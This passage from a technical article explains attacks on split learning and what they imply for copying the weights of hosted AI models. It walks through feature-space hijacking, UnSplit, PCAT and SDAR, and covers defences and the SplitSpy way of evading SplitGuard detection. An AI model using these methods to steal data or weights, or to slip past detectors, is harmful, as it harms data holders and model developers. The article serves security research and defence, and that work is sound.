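# Attacks on split learning and what they show about research access to hosted AI models

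## How split learning works and what crosses between the parties

In split learning, two parties train one neural network together, and each holds part of it. Usually one party has private data, such as a hospital's scans, and the other has the computing power. They exchange activations, which are numbers the network computes partway through, and gradients, which each side uses to correct its part. They don't share their data or their parts of the network. Since 2020, researchers have published a series of attacks that use the exchanged numbers to uncover much of what the method was supposed to hide.

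The developer of a hosted AI model runs it on its own machines and keeps its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it behaves, while outsiders reach it only through an interface. Researchers who want to study the model would often like to see and alter its activations and gradients, which would put them in much the same position as a party in split learning. The attacks on split learning might therefore show that this kind of access lets an outsider copy the weights, but that doesn't follow automatically. In most of the attacks, the party with the large part of the network goes after the data of the party with the small part, whereas the worry about hosted models is that an outsider will copy the weights of the developer, who holds the large part.

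### Layers, weights and gradients

A neural network is a calculation arranged in steps called layers. The first layer takes the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights and adds up the products. It then usually applies a simple fixed function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and passes on the results, which are called its activations. The last layer's output is the prediction.

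Training means finding weights that give good predictions. Each training example comes with a label, the correct answer. A loss function compares the prediction with the label and produces a single number, the loss, which is higher when the prediction is worse. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. If the gradient is −24, raising the weight by 0.001 lowers the loss by about 0.024. To lower the loss, training subtracts from each weight its gradient multiplied by a small number called the learning rate, and repeats this many thousands of times.

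Backpropagation computes the gradients by working backwards from the loss. At each layer, it uses the chain rule to compute the gradient for the layer's weights and the gradient for the activations that came into the layer. Split learning is possible because the previous layer needs only the gradient for those activations to continue the calculation. It needs no other information about the layers after it, not even how many there are.

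### One round of training

Gupta and Raskar (2018) proposed split learning in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*. They intended it for fields such as health care and finance, where organisations with data are often not allowed to share it and lack the computing resources to train a large network alone. They called the party with the data Alice and the party with the supercomputer Bob; later papers call them the client and the server. The two divide the network at one layer, called the cut layer. The client holds the layers up to and including the cut layer, and the server holds the rest.

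1. The client runs some of its private examples through its layers and obtains the activations of the cut layer.
2. It sends these cut-layer activations to the server, together with the labels.
3. The server runs the activations through its own layers, obtains predictions and computes the loss.
4. The server backpropagates through its layers as far as the cut and updates its weights.
5. It sends the client the gradient of the loss with respect to the cut-layer activations (the cut-layer gradient).
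6. The client continues the backpropagation through its own layers and updates its weights.

Papers on split learning usually call the cut-layer activations "smashed data", a name that suggests more destruction than takes place.

Split learning gives the same result as ordinary training because the chain rule applies no matter which machine does each step. Gupta and Raskar proved this and tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Their split network classified 92.43% of test images correctly, against 92.45% for the same network on one machine. Several clients can take turns training, each starting from the latest client weights of the one before. A single client with a tenth of the data reached only 72.53%, so clients have a strong incentive to cooperate.

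Split learning also requires less computation from each client than federated learning, in which every client trains a full copy of the network and a server averages the results. Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018) reported in *Split learning for health* that with 100 clients, each needed about 0.15 trillion arithmetic operations under split learning and 29.4 trillion under federated learning.

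### Versions that keep the labels at home, and versions for many clients

The basic round gives the server the labels, which for a hospital may be diagnoses. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* that the exposure is worse for a language model, because each label is the next word or piece of a word, so a list of the labels is the private text itself.

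Both 2018 papers therefore describe a U-shaped version, in which the client keeps the first and last layers and the server holds only the middle. The server sends the output of its last layer to the client, which finishes the calculation, computes the loss with its own labels and returns the gradient for that output. The server backpropagates through the middle layers and sends the client the usual cut-layer gradient. Activations and gradients each cross twice per round, which doubles the traffic, but neither inputs nor labels leave the client.

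In another arrangement from Vepakomma and colleagues, a radiology centre and a pathology laboratory hold different data about the same patients. Each runs its own first layers, and the server joins their activations and runs the remaining layers. In this kind of arrangement, one party alone may hold the labels. Fu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*, give the example of a car rental company that knows which customers proved risky and pays a bank for its data on the same people.

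When clients take turns training, most of them sit idle. Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues (2020) avoid this in *SplitFed* by combining split learning with federated learning. All clients run their layers in parallel, and a main server processes their activations and returns each client's cut-layer gradient. A second server averages the clients' updated layers and sends the result back to all of them. The main server either trains a separate copy of its own layers for each client and averages the copies, or works through the clients in random order and updates a single copy. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020) note in *Unleashing the Tiger* that two servers are necessary because one server with both parts of the network would defeat the scheme. In split federated learning, every client also holds the current weights of the client's part, which matters when the client is the attacker.

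### A round worked by hand

The smallest network that two parties can split has one weight on each side. In this example, the client's weight is *a* = 0.5 and the server's is *b* = 3. The client's private input is *x* = 2 and its label is *y* = 5. The loss is the squared difference between prediction and label, and the learning rate is 0.01.

The client computes its activation, *z* = *a* × *x* = 1, and sends 1 and the label 5 to the server. The server predicts *b* × *z* = 3, so the loss is (3 − 5)² = 4. The gradient for the prediction is 2 × (3 − 5) = −4. The server uses this to compute the gradient for its weight, −4 × *z* = −4, and the gradient for the activation, −4 × *b* = −12. It changes its weight from 3 to 3.04 and sends −12 to the client. The client multiplies −12 by its input to get the gradient for its weight, −24, and changes that weight from 0.5 to 0.74. The network now predicts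 0.74 × 2 × 3.04, or about 4.5, on the same example, and the loss has fallen from 4 to about 0.25.

- From client to server: the activation 1 and the label 5.
- From server to client: the cut-layer gradient −12.
- Never sent: the input 2, the weights 0.5 and 3, the prediction 3, the loss 4, and the weight gradients −24 and −4.

In a network this small, the three numbers that crossed are enough to work out most of the rest. Suppose the client knows that the server's part is a single weight and that the loss is squared error. Then 2 × (*b* − 5) × *b* must equal −12, so *b* is either 2 or 3. The client can find out which by sending one more request before the server updates its weight. For an activation of 2 with the label 5, the gradient would be −4 if the weight were 2 and 6 if it were 3. A request like this, in which a party submits an input and a label of its choosing and receives the gradient,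 is called a gradient query.

The server can do something similar. It cannot work out *x* from the activation alone, because infinitely many pairs of numbers multiply to 1. But if the client processes the same example again in the next step, the activation is 1.48. The increase of 0.48 equals 0.01 × 12 × *x*², so *x* is 2 or −2. To do this, the server must know the client's learning rate and recognise the repeated example.

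The toy example also shows why the U-shaped version keeps whole layers on the client's side and not just the loss calculation. If the server sent its prediction, 3, and the client returned the gradient, −4, the server could solve 2 × (3 − *y*) = −4 for the label *y*.

None of this algebra carries over directly to real networks, which have millions of weights or more and non-linear steps between layers. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023) observe in *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* that an attacker can fully recover a single linear layer from one gradient, cannot determine some signs in a particular two-layer network from gradients alone, and can only make an approximate copy of anything deeper.

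### What the designers said it protects

Gupta and Raskar set three requirements: the client need not share its data, the server controls the design of the network, and the server keeps some of the weights needed to use the finished network. The last requirement protects the server, and people tend to forget it because nearly all later discussion is about patients and hospitals. In *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, a survey of attacks, Khan and Michalas (2025) also list keeping raw data with the client and each party's part of the model confidential among the method's goals.

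The original arguments that split learning keeps each party's secrets are weak. Gupta and Raskar sketched one, reasoning that the server must discover the client's weights before it can reconstruct the data. A layer's units can be reordered without changing what the network computes, and they argued that a layer of 4,096 units has so many equivalent orderings that trying one per second would take longer than the age of the universe. But an attacker can use any equivalent ordering, and nobody searches for weights by trying orderings one at a time. Thapa and colleagues also claimed that clients who see only cut-layer gradients cannot infer the server's weights. The two-weight network above is a counterexample, though a very easy one.

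Pasquini and colleagues called the protection "security through obscurity". They also describe the protocol differently from Gupta and Raskar's original, in a way that affects several attacks. In their version, the clients choose the architecture (the number, size and type of the layers) and the server does not know what the client's part looks like. In the original, the server designs the network and sends the client a description of the client's layers, so it already knows the architecture, which gives it a considerable advantage in an attack.

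### Five questions to ask of any attack

Two attacks on split learning can have almost nothing in common except the protocol. Five questions bring out the differences.

1. Who attacks? The attacker may be the server or a client, and may behave in one of two ways. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol and tries to learn secrets from what it legitimately receives. Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2022), in *UnSplit*, stress that a client has no means of telling such a server from an innocent one. A malicious party departs from the protocol, for instance by sending forged gradients, and so risks detection.

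2. What is hidden? It may be the inputs, the labels or the hidden part of the network, meaning the layers whose weights the attacker does not hold. Where the attacker wants the hidden part, "stealing the model" can mean two things. Weight recovery yields the victim's actual weights, up to changes that leave the network's behaviour the same. A functional copy merely behaves much like the victim, and its weights may be quite different.

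3. What does the attacker already hold? This might be the architecture of the hidden part, some of the network's weights, a few labelled examples, or auxiliary data, which is data of the attacker's own that resembles the victim's.

4. What may it choose to send? Here the two sides are far from equal. The server cannot run inputs of its choice through the client's layers, and all it can tamper with is the gradient it returns. A client decides everything the server's layers receive, both activations and labels.

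5. What does it get back? In the basic version the client receives a gradient and never a prediction. Li and colleagues found that established copying attacks work very well on a split network once the client can also see predictions, and they therefore assume a server that withholds them. The developer of a hosted model can hardly do that, since the output is what customers come for.

The table groups the main attacks by attacker and target. It draws on two surveys, Khan and Michalas and *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025), with additions from the papers already named. In the row on language models, fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on new data.

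| Attack | Attacker | Target | What the attacker already holds | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-space hijacking | Malicious server | Clients' inputs | Auxiliary data | Pasquini and colleagues |
| Reconstruction by a fellow client | Malicious client | Other clients' data | The client layers, which all clients share | Pasquini and colleagues |
| UnSplit | Honest-but-curious server | Inputs, labels, functional copy of the client's layers | Architecture of the client's layers | Erdoğan and colleagues |
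| Pseudo-client attack (PCAT) | Honest-but-curious server | Inputs, functional copy of the client's layers | A little auxiliary data | Khan and Michalas |
| Model completion | Client without labels | Labels | Its own trained layers, a few dozen labelled examples | Fu and colleagues |
| Extraction by gradient queries | Malicious client | Functional copy of the server's layers | Weights of the client's layers, architecture and loss function of the server's | Li and colleagues |
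| Bidirectional reconstruction (BiSR) | Server | Private text used for fine-tuning | The public model from which fine-tuning started | Liu and colleagues |
| Poisoning and backdoors | Malicious client or server | Behaviour of the trained network | Varies | Shabbir and colleagues |

Extraction by gradient queries is the only attack here in which a client targets the server's layers, the direction that matters for hosted models. The surveys also give this direction little attention. Khan and Michalas's main table of attacks records whether an attacker gains features or labels but has no column for the server's weights. Shabbir and colleagues sort attacks into data reconstruction, label inference, property inference (learning some general attribute of the private data) and model manipulation, with no category for theft of the server's layers. Their supplement does include a client that copies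 the server's part, but only as a step towards reconstructing training data.

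## Feature-space hijacking: the server trains the client's network to reveal its data

In split learning, the client updates its weights using a gradient that the server sends and the client cannot check. The gradient is supposed to come from the agreed task, such as classifying scans, but a malicious server can compute it from a different task, and the client will then train its layers for that one. Pasquini and colleagues used this in an attack they called feature-space hijacking. The feature space is the range of activations that the client's layers produce. Over many rounds, the server steers the client's layers into a feature space that it designed and knows how to decode, so it can recover the private inputs from the activations.

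The server needs auxiliary data from the same domain as the clients' data, such as photographs of faces if the clients hold photographs of faces. These examples need no labels, and none of them has to appear in the clients' data. The server doesn't need to know the client network's architecture, weights or purpose. Newer work such as *LightSplit* (2026) still treats hijacking as the standard active attack, in contrast to attacks such as UnSplit and PCAT, in which the server follows the protocol.

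### Three networks and three losses

The server trains three networks of its own instead of the layers it was supposed to train. An encoder, *E*, turns an input into activations of the same size as the client's. A decoder, *R*, turns activations of that size back into an input. A discriminator, *D*, takes a set of activations and estimates the probability that they came from the encoder rather than the client. In the losses below, *f* is the client's layers, *x* is the client's private examples and *u* is the server's auxiliary data.

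- **Encoder and decoder:** the mean squared difference between *R*(*E*(*u*)) and *u*. This loss is small when the decoder restores the original image from the encoder's activations.
- **Discriminator:** log(1 − *D*(*E*(*u*))) + log(*D*(*f*(*x*))). This loss falls as *D* returns values closer to 1 for the encoder's activations and closer to 0 for the client's.
- **Client's layers:** log(1 − *D*(*f*(*x*))). This loss falls as *D* returns values closer to 1 for the client's activations, which means that they look more like the encoder's. If *D* returns 0.1, the loss is about −0.1, and if *D* returns 0.9, it is about −2.3.

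The second and third losses oppose each other, as in a generative adversarial network, a common method for training image generators. In the experiments, the researchers used the Wasserstein loss, a variant that makes this training more stable. One round of the attack goes as follows.

1. The client sends its cut-layer activations, as usual.
2. The server runs a batch of auxiliary data through the encoder and decoder and updates both to lower the first loss.
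3. It updates the discriminator to lower the second loss.
4. It computes the third loss on the client's activations and backpropagates through the discriminator as far as the cut.
5. It sends the resulting gradient to the client, which updates its layers as the protocol requires.

After enough rounds, the client's activations fall in the same region as the encoder's. The server then applies its decoder to the client's activations to get approximate copies of the private inputs.

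The one-weight client from the previous section shows the idea on a small scale. Suppose its private inputs are numbers between 1 and 3, and the server has other numbers from the same range. The simplest encoder and decoder leave every number unchanged. The client's weight is 0.5, so its activations lie between 0.5 and 1.5, and the server can see that they are too small. The server sends negative gradients, which raise the client's weight, until the activations run from 1 to 3 like the server's own numbers. The client's weight is then 1, and every activation it sends equals the private input.

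### What the server recovered

Pasquini and colleagues tested the attack on four sets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), Omniglot (handwritten characters in 1,623 classes, with few examples of each) and CelebA (celebrity faces). The reconstructions became accurate after about 1,000 rounds for the digits and clothing, 2,000 for Omniglot and 3,000 for the faces. With batches of 64 images, 1,000 rounds is about one pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images.

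They also cut the client's network at four different depths, which affected how fast the attack converged but made almost no difference to the final error. Keeping more layers on the client, as researchers often advise, did little to protect the data because a hijacking server trains those layers too. The advice makes sense against a server that only observes, since activations from deeper layers carry less of the input.

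The auxiliary data doesn't have to match the private data closely. The researchers attacked CelebA using UTKFace, which contains faces of several ethnicities aged from 0 to 116, and the mismatch barely changed the error. When they swapped the datasets, the server reconstructed infants and black-and-white photographs, which don't occur in CelebA. They also removed one digit from the auxiliary data and trained for 15,000 rounds. The server still reconstructed the missing digit, with only slightly higher error except when the digit was zero. The hardest case was TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, with auxiliary data from only 10 of them. The reconstructions had altered colours and lacked some detail, but the subjects remained recognisable.

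The reconstructions get worse as the images become more varied. *SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023) reran the attack and scored the reconstructions by structural similarity, where identical images score 1. The average was 0.85 on MNIST, 0.52 on CIFAR-10 and 0.23 on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

A server that wants only one fact about each example can replace the decoder with a classifier and train the classifier and encoder together on auxiliary data labelled accordingly. The client's layers then learn to produce activations from which a single linear layer can predict that fact. Pasquini and colleagues used this method to infer the gender of people in CelebA and UTKFace with more than 90% accuracy, in fewer rounds than full reconstruction takes. On a set of photographs of 40 people, the server soon identified every person correctly,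 but this required labelled pictures of the same people. The server also knows which client sent each example, because each client's activations arrive separately in split learning.

### The server gets the data but no copy of the client's layers

The attacker's ideal loss would make *f*(*x*) equal *E*(*x*) for every private input *x*, turning the client's layers into a copy of the encoder. The server can't compute that loss because it doesn't have *x*, so it uses a discriminator that only compares the two collections of activations. Pasquini and colleagues describe the result as matching feature spaces, not matching functions.

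In the one-weight example, if the inputs ran from −3 to 3, a client whose weight started at −0.5 would end at −1. Its activations would then have the same distribution as the server's own numbers, but every decoded input would have the wrong sign.

Something similar happens with real images. In *Feature Space Hijacking Attacks against Differentially Private Split Learning*, Gawron and Stubbings (2022) removed all bags from the auxiliary Fashion-MNIST data, and the decoder reconstructed some of the private bags as shoes. The client's activations for those bags were in the right region of feature space, but in a part that the decoder turns into shoes.

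There is also little reason to copy the client's layers, because under hijacking they learn the task the server made up instead of the agreed one. The server strongly influences the client's weights but doesn't find out what they are.

### Why the client can't simply check

The client needs only a gradient from the server to continue backpropagation, and a gradient doesn't record the loss that produced it. The client therefore can't tell which loss the server used, or even whether the server's layers exist. Pasquini and colleagues saw no way to stop the server from controlling the client's learning without redesigning the protocol from scratch. Clients also have some influence over what the server's layers learn, and the same paper describes a malicious client that uses it to generate images resembling other clients' data.

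The obvious way for a client to detect the attack is to measure whether the network is getting better at its task. A client in federated learning can measure this itself because it holds the whole network, but a client in split learning has to ask the server. The server can separately train a network on the real task, using the activations it receives, and report that network's performance. It also reports the error on test examples, so it can persuade clients to keep training until its reconstructions of their data are good enough.

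Keeping the labels on the client, as U-shaped split learning does, doesn't prevent the attack either. The server can train a dummy network whose outputs keep the client's loss falling, while sending the client's first layers gradients from the discriminator.

A client could instead train a small classifier on its own activations and treat low accuracy as a sign of hijacking. Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2022) tested this in *SplitGuard* with a server that trained on random labels. On MNIST, the client's classifier reached 92.1% accuracy with an honest server and 91.5% with the dishonest one. On CIFAR-10, it reached 28.3% and 28.9%, respectively. A hijacking server would be even harder to catch this way, because it needs activations that contain enough information to reconstruct the input, and that is usually enough to train a classifier too.

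### Distance correlation and differential privacy

Some of split learning's designers had already proposed a defence that reduces how much the activations reveal. It uses distance correlation, a measure of how strongly two sets of quantities depend on each other. To compute it, one lists the distances between every pair of inputs in a batch and between every pair of their activations, centres both tables, and measures how closely the two tables vary together. The result is 0 for independent quantities and at most 1. Training then minimises

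α₁ × (distance correlation between *x* and *f*(*x*)) + α₂ × (task loss).

The client can compute the first term by itself, so the server can't remove it. Pasquini and colleagues tested their attack against this defence on MNIST. With α₁ at 100, the attack worked as well as before. The defence began to work only at very high values, up to 10,000, where the privacy term outweighs everything else and the network can't learn a legitimate task either. Even then, the server could restore the attack by multiplying its own loss by 25, because it controls the second term. A client could cap the size of incoming gradients, but this would also weaken the signal from an honest server.

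A low distance correlation also does not guarantee that the data is hidden. On CelebA, Pasquini and colleagues trained an encoder and decoder to minimise distance correlation and reconstruction error at once. The distance correlation fell as low as in a network trained only to minimise it, yet the decoder could still recover the faces. A server could use such an encoder as the target for its hijacking, and the client's defence would then no longer work. In the experiment, though, the researchers trained the encoder directly on the images and did not steer a client towards it.

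Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can affect the result of a computation. During training, the client caps the size of the gradients and adds random noise before it updates its weights. Adding or removing one example can then change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about e^ε, where ε is a parameter that sets the strength of the guarantee. This factor is 1.6 for ε = 0.5 and 22,000 for ε = 10, and at ε = 100 it is so large that the guarantee is practically meaningless.

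Gawron and Stubbings added this defence to the client's side and ran the hijacking attack on MNIST. At ε = 10, the reconstructions were poor after 10,000 rounds but very accurate after 100,000. At ε = 0.5, they were still poor after 100,000 rounds, although the error was falling steadily. They conclude that differential privacy "can at most delay" the attack, but for the strictest setting this is an extrapolation, since they stopped before the attack succeeded.

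But their explanation is convincing. Differential privacy stops a trained network from memorising individual examples, so nobody can extract them from its weights later. In hijacking, the server instead recovers each example from the activations the client sends for it. If the noise still lets the client's layers learn something useful from the server's gradients, it also lets them learn the task the server substitutes.

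Gawron and Stubbings had some success protecting the images by simplifying them before training. They compressed CelebA with principal component analysis, which describes each image by the few patterns that account for most of the variation. When they kept only a handful of components, the celebrities in the reconstructions were no longer identifiable. But the network may no longer perform well on such simplified images, and the server may still infer sensitive attributes.

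### Detecting the attack

A hijacking server leaves traces in its gradients, and a client that notices them early can stop before the decoder produces anything useful.

SplitGuard can detect hijacking because the hijacking loss contains no labels. The client occasionally sends a batch with random labels. An honest server's gradients for this batch should be larger than usual and point in a different direction, because the model has to unlearn right answers to learn wrong ones. A hijacking server's gradients should look the same as before. The client compares the random-label gradients with the normal ones by angle and size, subtracts the difference between two random halves of the normal gradients, and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. In the experiments, a score below 0.9 counted as suspicious. The client discards the gradients from the random batches, and the researchers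 found no consistent loss of accuracy.

How quickly the client should raise the alarm depends on how many false alarms it can tolerate. The "fast" rule in the table acts on a single low score, while the "voting" rule waits for a majority vote across groups of scores. Each cell gives the share of honest training runs that triggered a false alarm, followed by how much of the first pass through the data was complete when the client detected a real attack. Every method in the table caught all ordinary hijacking attacks in 100 runs.

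| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SplitGuard, fast | 1%; 1.6% | 9%; 1.6% | 20%; 11% | 90%; 12% |
| SplitGuard, voting | 0%; 55% | 0%; 55% | 2%; 70% | 11%; 65% |
| SplitOut | 0%; 1.1% | 0%; 1.1% | 2%; 1.3% | 14%; 1.3% |

SplitGuard works less well on harder tasks because random labels stand out only once the network can classify, which it can't yet do early in training on CIFAR-100. Under the fast rule, the client detected the attack before the server recovered much more than noise. If the client waits longer to decide, the server recovers better images, especially simple ones like digits.

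In *Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2023, Fu, Ma and colleagues showed that a server can evade SplitGuard. In their attack, SplitSpy, the server also trains a network honestly and uses it to find examples whose labels look implausible. It returns honest gradients for those examples and hijacking gradients for the rest. SplitGuard's scores were then indistinguishable from those of honest training, and the reconstructions of CIFAR-10 images were about as good as those from an undetected ordinary attack.

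The same authors proposed a method, Gradients Scrutinizer, that gives the server no test to recognise. When a server honestly trains a classifier, the gradients it sends tend to be more similar for examples with the same label than for examples with different labels. A loss without labels shouldn't produce this pattern. The method tracks the gap between the two kinds of similarity, how much their ranges overlap, and how smoothly they change over time, since adversarial training is unstable. It detected hijacking at step 59 on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. That is about the earliest it could have done so, because it starts at step 50 and needs ten steps for a decision.

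Fu and colleagues also tried four ways of evading their own detector. In one, the server sent a mixture of gradients that was 80% honest, and in another it alternated ten honest steps with ten hijacking steps. The other two made the attacker's networks depend on labels. The detector caught all four before the server recovered anything meaningful, though it was less reliable with batches of 16 and with an uneven version of MNIST.

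The proof that hijacking gradients have the same average for every label is weaker than it looks. The loss contains no labels, but the gradient depends on the activations, which differ between a picture of a one and a picture of an eight, so the average gradient can still differ by label. The experiments are a better reason to trust the method.

SplitOut compares the server's gradients directly with honest ones. Before the real training begins, the client trains a local version of the whole network on 1% of its data, which takes fewer than ten batches, and keeps the resulting gradients as honest examples. A standard algorithm called local outlier factor then checks whether each gradient from the server lies in a much sparser neighbourhood than the honest ones. If most of the last ten gradients do, the client stops training. SplitOut caught every SplitSpy attack and at least 98% of attacks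 in which the server mixed hijacking with honest training.

For this, the client needs enough computing power to run the whole network briefly, and it must know the architecture of the server's layers. Many server operators would prefer to keep that architecture private. When the researchers gave the client a smaller network than the real one, it had to use 75% of its data, and the false alarm rate was 4% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on CIFAR-100.

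Erdoğan and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments on all three detection methods begin the attack at the start of training. A server could instead train honestly for several passes through the data before attacking. Honest gradients late in training may look unusual compared with early ones, so a client that keeps watching could have trouble distinguishing honest late training from an attack. The tests also cover only image classifiers and attacks that align feature spaces, and other kinds of hijacking might leave different traces.

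### Masking the activations

Another option is to keep the server from reading the activations. *Make Split, not Hijack* (Khan, Budzys and Michalas, 2024) does this with function secret sharing, a cryptographic technique that splits a function into two parts. Each of two servers holds one part, which by itself reveals nothing about the function, and their outputs add up to the function's output. The client adds a random mask to its activations before sending them, and the servers compute on the masked values. The scheme does not hide the labels, and it depends on the two servers not colluding.

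On MNIST, the protection lowered accuracy from 99% with ordinary split learning to about 97%, and increased the time for ten passes through the data from 1.4 minutes to 192. The network had only two convolutional layers on the client's side and two fully connected layers on the servers'.

A more serious problem is that the security proof assumes a corrupted server is honest-but-curious, meaning that it still follows the protocol, whereas a hijacking server sends forged gradients. Shabbir and colleagues observe that defences for split learning often make this assumption. The mask probably prevents a single server from decoding the activations, since the server never sees them unmasked and has nothing to train a discriminator on. But if the server departs from the protocol, nothing in the scheme stops it from corrupting what the client learns.

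As a practical alternative, Gawron and Stubbings suggest running only certified training code, in a secure computing environment, on every machine that holds part of the network. This would stop the server from choosing the loss. But the server's owner, who supplies the computing power, would have to make a large concession by accepting outside control over its machines.

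## Inversion and model stealing by a server that follows the protocol

A client can't detect an honest-but-curious server by examining the gradients, because the server returns exactly those the protocol requires and runs the attack on its own machines. The server can use the client's cut-layer activations and its own layers, which it trained together with the client's. In the basic version of split learning, it also has the labels.

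The server may want the private inputs, a functional copy of the client's layers, or both. *PCAT* (Gao and Zhang, 2023) gives a commercial reason for wanting the copy. A company that supplies computing power may share the income from the finished network with the client that supplied the data. With a copy of the client's layers, the company could run the whole network alone and keep all the income.

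### Guessing the input and the weights together

The UnSplit attack needs no data. The server knows only the architecture of the client's layers, as it would in Gupta and Raskar's original protocol. It builds a copy, *f′*, with that architecture and random weights, and starts from a guessed input, *x′*. It then adjusts both guesses until the copy's activations match the activations *f*(*x*) that the client sent for the private input *x*. There are two quantities to minimise:

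- **For the guessed input:** the mean squared difference between *f′*(*x′*) and *f*(*x*), plus λ × the total variation of *x′*.
- **For the guessed weights:** the mean squared difference between *f′*(*x′*) and *f*(*x*).

Total variation measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, so this term favours smooth images over noise. Erdoğan and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for shallow cuts and 1 for deeper ones. The server takes some gradient steps on the input with the weights fixed, then some on the weights with the input fixed, and repeats. Adjusting both at once often gave poor results.

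The search is difficult because, as with the one-weight client, many combinations of weights and inputs produce the same activations. A layer that processes images allows fewer combinations because it applies the same small set of weights to every patch of the image, and the total variation term excludes many wrong guesses. The number of combinations still grows quickly with each hidden layer.

Erdoğan and colleagues tested the copy by measuring how well it classified new images. The client's layers don't produce predictions by themselves, so this accuracy also depends on the later layers. All three datasets have ten classes, so guessing would score 10%.

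| Depth of the hidden part | MNIST (original 98%) | Fashion-MNIST (original 88%) | CIFAR-10 (original 71%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.45% | 86.11% | 58.03% |
| 2 | 95.69% | 84.34% | 54.02% |
| 3 | 93.75% | 81.24% | 55.15% |
| 4 | 76.27% | 66.17% | 43.69% |
| 5 | 65.27% | 11.54% | 46.75% |
| 6 | 63.3% | 16.12% | 18.54% |

These networks are shallower than the table suggests. When Gao and Zhang compare their own attack with UnSplit on MNIST, they list the depth 3 result under one layer and the depth 6 result under two, because they count a convolution (the step that has weights) and the two fixed steps after it as one layer. The sharp fall between depths 3 and 4 therefore probably comes from the second set of hidden weights.

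The attack also recovers inputs, even before the network has been trained. On MNIST, the average error was 0.084 against a trained client and 0.097 against an untrained one. But inversion works much less well on larger networks. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, a 2024 paper that proposes a rival attack, tested UnSplit on a standard image network trained on CIFAR-10. The structural similarity between the reconstructions and the originals was only 0.17 at the shallowest cut.

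UnSplit is also slow. Each image took one to five minutes on a personal computer, so the 60,000 training images of MNIST would take about six weeks even at one minute each.

### Using the server's own layers to train a substitute

Gao and Zhang's pseudo-client attack (PCAT) avoids this double search. The server doesn't know the client's architecture, but it has a small labelled dataset for the same task, between 0.1% and 5% of the size of the private one. It builds a substitute client network and connects it to the layers it trained with the real client. It then runs its own examples through the combined network and adjusts only the substitute until the predictions are right. The server's layers work well only with activations like those they received in training, so the substitute has to learn to produce similar ones.

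In the one-weight network, training ends with the client's weight at about 0.82 and the server's at about 3.06. Suppose the server has one example of its own, an input of 4 with the label 10. The substitute's weight *w* must satisfy 3.06 × *w* × 4 = 10, so *w* is about 0.82. The server has found the client's weight without using any of the client's activations. In a real network, many different substitutes give the right predictions, so the server gets a functional copy at best.

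The server can attack after training has finished, but the attack works better during training. Each round then goes as follows.

1. The client sends activations and labels as usual.
2. The server picks examples of its own with the same labels and runs them through the substitute and then through its current layers.
3. It computes the loss on these examples and updates only the substitute.
4. It updates its own layers using only the client's activations, and returns the usual gradient.

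Gao and Zhang compared the two methods on MNIST with ten images, one for each digit. A network that the server trained on those images alone reached 51.33% accuracy. A substitute trained with the finished server layers reached 83.05%, and one trained alongside the real client reached 90.7%. The original network, trained on 60,000 images, reached 99.18%.

Snapshots of the server's layers during training help because the finished layers alone constrain a substitute client only loosely. They map many different activations to the right label, so with ten images a substitute can satisfy them without behaving much like the client. A substitute that must work with each snapshot in turn is more constrained. Liu and colleagues explain that it follows the real client's path through training, which keeps it from settling on a solution with different internal features. Gao and Zhang's measurements support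 this, since the activations of the substitute trained on successive snapshots were closer to the client's.

The first snapshots are an exception because the server's layers haven't learned anything useful yet. Skipping the first 100 batches raised the substitute's accuracy from 89.57% to 91.05%.

The same method works on a complete network whose outputs the attacker can see. With 100 labelled images, Gao and Zhang's copy reached 73.52% accuracy when trained on those images alone, 82.06% when also trained on the finished network's outputs, and 88.44% when also trained on the outputs of successive versions of the network.

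The next table compares PCAT with UnSplit by the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the original network and the network with the copied layers.

| Data | Hidden layers | PCAT | UnSplit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 0.20 | 4.25 |
| MNIST | 2 | 1.09 | 34.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 2.10 | 27.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 4.78 | 48.88 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1 | 1.33 | not tested |
| Tiny ImageNet | 2 | 3.49 | not tested |

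The comparison isn't quite fair to UnSplit, because its original network on CIFAR-10 was much weaker than PCAT's, at 71% accuracy against 93.2%. PCAT's results also depend on how much data the server has. With two hidden layers on CIFAR-10, the gap was 14.6 points when the server had 50 images per class, about 1% of the private set, and under 4 points when it had 250.

A more serious weakness is that in most of these experiments the server's images came from the client's private set, which split learning is supposed to keep from the server. Gao and Zhang also tried images from other sources, and the less those images resembled the client's, the less accurate the copies were.

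### Matching the client's activations

PCAT can also recover inputs. The server trains a decoder to turn the substitute's activations back into images, then applies it to the real client's activations. The server refines each reconstruction until the substitute maps it to the activations the client sent.

A decoder trained on the substitute works on the real client only if the two produce similar activations. The server's layers discard much of what they receive, so quite different activations can lead to the same prediction. This doesn't matter if the server only needs to run the network without the client, but the decoder may fail on the real client's activations.

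*Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, NDSS 2025) demonstrated the failure with a simple attack much like PCAT. The substitute performed well on the server's own data. The decoder reconstructed the server's images accurately but the private images poorly.

Their solution, SDAR, uses the discriminator from feature-space hijacking in a different way. A hijacking server uses it to change the client's layers, while an SDAR server uses it to change only the substitute. The server trains a first discriminator, *D*₁, to tell the client's activations from the substitute's, and a second, *D*₂, to tell real images from decoded private ones. Each discriminator returns the probability that what it sees is genuine. The two losses are:

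- **Substitute:** task loss on the server's data − 0.02 × log *D*₁(substitute's activations).
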